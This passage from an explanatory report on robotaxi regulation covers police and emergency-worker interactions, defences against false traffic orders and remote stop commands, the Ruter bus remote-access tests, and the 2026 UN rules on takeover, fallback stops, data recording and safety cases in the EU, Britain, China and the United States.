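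The law also covers traffic violations by cars with no driver to fine. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Officers can now issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but a series of them gives the DMV evidence for restricting the company's permit.

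Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis blocked emergency workers. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists requirements for licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Texas had previously let companies run driverless cars without a specific state permit. A response plan tells emergency workers how to deal with a company's vehicles, but a fire crew has to remember several procedures if every company has its own. California's common requirements for telephone lines and exclusion orders reduce that problem.

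In July 2026 NHTSA warned the industry that an automated vehicle unable to interact safely with emergency workers is a danger to the public. According to *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026), the agency called companies to meetings by the end of the month to propose immediate solutions. Emergency service leaders had told NHTSA that driverless cars, particularly Waymo's, were "backsliding". They described cars that broke traffic laws, froze on active roads and failed to interpret basic safety markers.

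These complaints do not show that each car was behaving worse. Waymo's fleet was growing, so emergency workers would have had more trouble with its cars even if each car caused problems at the same rate as before. The complaints still matter because delays to ambulance crews depend on the total number of blocked roads. Companies could help show whether individual cars are behaving worse by publishing how often their cars encounter emergency scenes and how often a person has to intervene.

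In the United States, responsibility for making sure that robotaxis obey police is divided between the states and NHTSA. States license human drivers and enforce traffic law, while NHTSA regulates vehicle safety. A robotaxi's software is both the driver and part of the vehicle. The November restriction and recalls used both routes, but only after the cars had gone into service. A test before then could put each car through a standard set of situations, including an officer who steps behind a lorry, a line of cones with a gap in it and a traffic break.

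### False orders in the street

A car that follows directions from people in the street may also follow an impostor's. Hogan asks what should happen if someone who isn't a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light. An impostor can fool a human driver too, but the driver can ask a question or notice that something is odd. A trick that works on one robotaxi will probably work on every car with the same software.

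Strict identity checks would do more harm than good if impostors are rare. If one traffic order in 10,000 were false, and a check caught every impostor but wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine orders, the cars would ignore about 100 orders from real officers and road workers for each impostor stopped.

The better approach is to require different evidence for different orders. A car can obey almost anyone who signals it to stop, provided that it can stop safely. This does little harm, because anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. Checking for uniforms would not have stopped the men in San Francisco who did this to harass a woman passenger, or the protesters there who immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

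An order to drive through a red light or into a closed road is more dangerous if it is false. The car should look for more evidence, such as a uniform, a patrol car or other traffic obeying the same person, and check that the way is clear. If the order is still in doubt, the car can contact a remote assistant, who could confirm with the police that officers are directing traffic there. Passengers also need a quick way to reach a remote assistant if someone blocking the car threatens them.

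### Stop commands sent from a distance

An electronic order can reach far more cars than a person in the street can, so a false one could do more damage. The usual protection is a digital signature. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if someone altered the message or created the code without the secret key. The message also needs a time and a unique number, so that the receiver can reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

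A signature shows which key was used to sign an order, but not whether the order is sensible. An official can select the wrong area, and someone can steal a key, so the system should limit what each key can do. A city fire department might be able to close streets in its own city for a few hours, while an order to stop a whole fleet would need approval from two people.

None of this helps if the rightful holder of the key can't be trusted. Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, examined this problem in 2025 when it tested two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It ran tests inside a mountain to block outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the battery and power control system over a mobile network. In theory, Yutong could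 use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

The buses had human drivers, and Yutong could not steer them remotely. The tests showed what the manufacturer could do, but not whether it had done so or planned to. Yutong said it followed local laws and used the vehicle data for maintenance and improvement. But an operator planning for a political crisis still has to consider the capability, because many buses could stop at once and the drivers might be unable to restart them.

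Ruter could disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card, but the bus would also lose useful remote services. Ruter planned stricter security requirements for future purchases and ways to inspect updates before they reached the buses. Inspection gives the operator a chance to reject a harmful change, although malicious code can be hard to find in a large update.

A robotaxi company has less freedom to disconnect its cars from the network, since it needs the connection for remote assistance and exclusion orders. It can limit the damage from false commands by separating these functions from the motor and battery controls. A remote stop command could then make the car look for a safe stopping place, as it normally would, instead of cutting its power in a fast lane. The car could also refuse to install software while moving, and a local control could let authorised staff restore it after a false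 command. If the driving software failed, an emergency worker would still need a physical way to stop the car that works without it.

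## The 2026 United Nations rules on takeover, fallback and stopping

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first international rules for vehicles that can drive without a person ready to take over. The rules also cover vehicles that need such a person. They address several problems that Cruise, Baidu and Waymo had faced, including where a car should stop, whether it may move after a collision and how it should respond to police. But they contain few numbers, and manufacturers must argue, with evidence, that their systems are safe.

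### Two instruments and their start dates

The forum adopted the requirements in two forms because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members mostly approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Members include the EU countries, Britain and Japan. One member's approval is valid in the others that apply the regulation. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty, which also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

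Neither applied to any car on the day of the vote. The United Nations (2026) issued the treaty notice for Regulation 185 on 30 July, giving governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date roughly one month after the vote, which does not match the notice.

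The forum's vote established the GTR, but the GTR has no legal force in any country by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 treaty should start a process to incorporate all or part of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to fit automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

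Officials are already working on amendments. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the forum's working papers, lists a second phase that starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and should produce proposals by January 2029. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, requested changes to the clauses on returning control to a person, where the adopted text leaves gaps.

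### Switching off and overriding

The older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, has applied since 2021 to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

Under Regulation 157, a driver can override the system by steering, but only if the force and its duration exceed a "reasonable" threshold. This prevents an accidental bump of the wheel, such as with a knee, from switching off the automated steering. The manufacturer sets the threshold and must justify it to the approval authority. The driver can also override the system by braking harder than it does. The system may weaken or ignore the driver's input if that input would cause an imminent collision.

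Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a clause from the draft of the 2026 rules that requires "immediate feedback" on whether an attempt to activate the system has worked. A driver who wrongly believes the automation is on may let go of the wheel.

As part of the switch-off procedure, the car has to confirm that the driver is "suitably engaged", which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at the "driving task relevant area". Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides this area into zones such as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The driver may need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the situation.

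A check like this could prevent crashes like the Autopilot ones described earlier, in which drivers had switched off the automatic steering without realising it. But the adopted text does not set out how control should pass from the car to the driver. Under the October requests, the car would keep safe control until the procedure was complete and gradually reduce its steering and braking as the driver took over. It could increase them again if it started to respond unsafely.

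A car that takes control back could save a driver who is still half-attentive, but it could also resist a driver who is swerving around something its sensors have missed. The 737 MAX pilots struggled in this way against a computer acting on false data. Regulation 157's exception for dangerous driver inputs carries the same risk, so manufacturers should have to show how the car responds to correct driver input when its sensors are wrong.

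Passengers in a driverless car need a way to stop it, but switching off the automation would leave nobody driving. Under the October requests, a car with a feature that doesn't rely on a person would begin a handover only if it could establish that someone was available to drive. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, requires that passengers have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the automation keeps steering and braking until the car has stopped.

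### A sensor failure on the motorway

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when its forward lidar fails. The driver is awake but absorbed in a film and does not respond. This table compares the rules that would apply.

| | Regulation 157 | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the driver to respond before the car starts a fallback stop | At least 10 seconds, unless the failure is severe | No fixed time |
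| Warnings | Must include a physical one, such as vibration, within 4 seconds | No set combination of signals |
| Braking during the stop | Normally no more than 4 m/s² | An annex table gives 4 m/s² |
| Using the automation again after the stop | Only after the driver restarts the engine and the system passes a self-check | Unsettled |

The car should have been monitoring the driver before the lidar failed. The draft GTR required it to check continuously that the fallback user, the person expected to take over, was "awake" and "correctly seated", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States. The Alliance objects that the draft did not define these words clearly. A driver watching a film could meet both conditions without being ready to drive.

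Once the lidar has failed, the car should slow down without waiting for the driver. If its remaining sensors can reliably detect a stationary vehicle no more than 100 metres ahead, and its brakes take half a second to act, it must be travelling at about 95 km/h or less to stop in time when braking at 4 m/s².

The car then issues a takeover request. Ignoring the initial slowdown, at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) it covers 333 metres during Regulation 157's 10 seconds. Braking to a stop takes another

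33.3² ÷ (2 × 4) = 139 metres

or 472 metres in total. Under the 2026 rules, the manufacturer would choose the time and defend it. The research described in the Tempe section recommends between 5 and 15 seconds depending on the situation, which is a good argument against one fixed figure. A 15-second allowance would add 167 metres to the total and a 5-second one would cut 167 metres from it. The danger is that a manufacturer picks a short time and supports it with tests on alert volunteers.

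It is also unclear when the time starts, because the adopted text does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins, a problem raised in the October requests. Under the changes proposed there, an early notice telling the driver to get ready would not count as the start. The changes would also require a light plus a sound or vibration, stronger warnings if the driver did not respond, and an automatic end to films and other entertainment that the car allows only while it is driving itself. Stopping the film would get this driver's attention only if it were playing on the car's own screen rather than on a phone.

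If the driver still does not respond, the car has to stop by itself. The software company AUTOCRYPT describes this duty in *The UN GTR for ADS*, and it applies whether the fallback user is missing or unresponsive. The October group still wants the relevant clause to explicitly mention failed handovers and faults that leave too little time to attempt a handover. After such a fault, the car would skip the takeover request and begin its fallback immediately, as a car with no fallback user would have to do.

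The rules specify when the car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a complete stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. SAE International argued in a comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that a car leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim for a safe location, whether or not it has a fallback user.

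If an automated car stops in the middle lane, its manufacturer might not have to report the stop as a failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International noted in April 2026 that the regulation requires a report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. In July the drafting group removed text about choosing where to stop from its guidance and left the matter for the second phase. Many of the robotaxis that stopped on fast roads in Wuhan could therefore count as having completed their fallback successfully, although the manufacturer might have to report any resulting crash separately.

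### Moving again after a stop or collision

Under Regulation 157, the system switches off after a fallback stop, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, and only if the system has passed a self-check and has no fault that affects its safe operation. In the example, the driver could drive away by hand, but the broken lidar should prevent the automation from starting.

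The 2026 rules are less clear. In September 2026 Britain submitted a list of open questions, including whether a feature should switch off after reaching a mitigated risk condition and what the car must still do once it has stopped. Requiring an engine restart would be awkward for a driverless taxi, since there may be nobody aboard to do it.

The EU's 2022 regulation offers a workable alternative. A fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator aboard or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. After a crash, one of them must confirm that the vehicle is in a safe state before it resumes normal operation. The weakness is that the vehicle's own checks can be enough, without confirmation from a person. The Cambrian line's server appeared normal after its restart although it had sent no speed restrictions, so a self-check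 has to test the function that failed, not just whether the computer is running.

The draft GTR was firmer on collisions. It required the car to try to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also quotes a duty, after a collision, of "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. A car that followed this rule would not have dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, provided it recognised the impact as a collision.

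The Alliance objects that the rule seems to rely on help arriving quickly, which does not happen everywhere in the United States. This is a fair concern on an unlit rural motorway, and the quoted wording makes no exception for a car on a level crossing. A remote operator could authorise moving the car in such cases, but would need good evidence that nobody was under it.

The guidance also covers orders from police and other agents at other times. A British proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs gives examples such as pulling over, giving way and avoiding a particular road. A car with a fallback user may respond by handing over control. For other cars, the manufacturer may rely partly on remote staff or let the agent drive. This flexibility suits many vehicle designs but would also permit arrangements like those that failed during the San Francisco blackout. Britain has proposed that the second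 phase consider requirements for cars whose expected remote support does not arrive.

### Recorded data

Every vehicle under the 2026 rules must have a data storage system for automated driving. Regulation 157 already required one that logs when the driving system switches on or off, requests a takeover or starts a fallback. According to the final changes listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the new rules also require the vehicle to keep images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it.

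That would cover most crashes but not all of their consequences. The Cruise robotaxi came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, so a recording triggered by the impact would have ended while she was still being dragged. If a lorry hit the stopped car in the motorway example half a minute after the lidar failed, the images would show only a stationary car. Investigators would need the event log to reconstruct the takeover request.

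The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries about the privacy of such data and of the cameras that monitor drivers. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, wants crash reports to record whether the car had requested a takeover, started a fallback or used remote assistance. It also wants companies to report the miles driven, since a crash count means little without mileage.

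### From fixed tests to a safety case

Regulation 157 shows what a precise requirement looks like. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs *v*² ÷ (2 × 6) metres to lose that difference, and dividing by *v* turns the distance into a time. The 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before full braking. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule also requires that the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. An inspector can test all this on a track.

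No list of such tests could cover a city. If a situation varied in only ten ways, such as the weather or the position of a cyclist, and each had five possible values, there would be

5¹⁰ = 9.8 million

combinations. Engineers could also tune a car to pass the published tests without making it safer elsewhere.

The 2026 rules rely more on the manufacturer's processes and evidence than on pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, which is an organised way to find and control risks from development until the vehicles leave service. It also writes a safety case for each automated feature, stating where and when the feature can drive, identifying the hazards, and supporting its claims with simulations,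 track tests and road tests. An authority assesses the case and may run its own tests. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious events.

In the motorway example, the manufacturer would have to explain in the safety case why the remaining sensors are good enough after the lidar fails, why the takeover time is long enough, and why stopping in the middle lane is acceptable if the car cannot reach the shoulder. An assessor could reject a weak explanation even if the car had passed every track test.

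### The dispute over vague duties

AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports rules that state what a car must achieve without prescribing its sensors or algorithms. Such rules can apply to technology that does not exist yet. AAMVA also sees an advantage in letting a manufacturer start in a small, well-mapped area and expand as it gathers evidence. But it wants independent experts to review companies' safety cases, and the companies to publish summaries of them.

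The most disputed requirement is that an automated car be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both object that the rules include no way to measure this, and both want objective criteria, but they disagree about who should review safety cases. Consumer Reports argues that without objective criteria and outside checks, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance opposes government review before cars go on sale in the United States and wants manufacturers to be able to use reviewers from their own staff. It argues that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages.

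If the Alliance is right about the shortage of expertise, that is a better reason to train assessors and limit early deployments than to let manufacturers assess themselves. Even outside reviewers can miss the important part of a safety case, as those on the Cambrian line did when they accepted the server that stored the line's speed restrictions. Automated cars may be harder to assess. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider special provisions for systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because it is hard to tell why such a model acted as it did.

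The Alliance's objection to absolute duties is stronger. The draft stated that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", but no design can guarantee that, and a rule that every manufacturer will eventually break does little to help an authority decide which cars to ban. Britain has also found that Regulation 185 does not provide for assessing some of its requirements. Two authorities could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same car, although countries are supposed to accept each other's approvals. In March 2027 the forum plans to adopt its guidance document, which should reduce such differences but cannot add new obligations.

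In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as governing motor sport, calls the rules a beginning and argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also warns regulators not to underestimate what they ask of a fallback user. The clearer warnings and gradual transfer of control requested in October would make that user's task easier, but the requests do not settle who is liable if the handover goes wrong.

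### The EU, Britain, China and the United States

The EU already approves some fully automated vehicles under its 2022 regulation. The version on EUR-Lex covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or between fixed points, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. Regulation 185 also covers cars that automate only part of a journey, such as a motorway stretch. Each member state's traffic law still determines where people may use automated vehicles.

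Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and in 2025 the government planned to bring all of it into force in the second half of 2027. The act uses almost the same benchmark as the UN rules, a "careful and competent" human driver. It also deals with the FIA's point about liability by making the person in the driving seat immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. After a takeover request, this immunity lasts until the time allowed for a response runs out, so the length of that period affects the driver's legal position as well as the car's safety.

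GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a Chinese representative told UN delegates that China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, drew on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions. The standard will cover only new vehicle types at first, and all types from July 2028. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes as part of its fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the motorway example, this would let the car leave the middle lane if it could still detect traffic beside and behind it.

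The United States helped write the GTR but is unlikely to copy it into law, because federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable and NHTSA has no system for approving cars before sale. Sidley still expects the GTR to influence American regulators and companies. In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. The agency is taking comments until July 2027.

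Congress could go further. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their powers. In its December 2024 survey, 52 per cent of American adults thought local governments should decide whether and how automated vehicles may use their roads, and 21 per cent disagreed. California used its own permits to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023 and Waymo's off the freeways in 2026. If a federal law removed that power, NHTSA would need a way to act as quickly.
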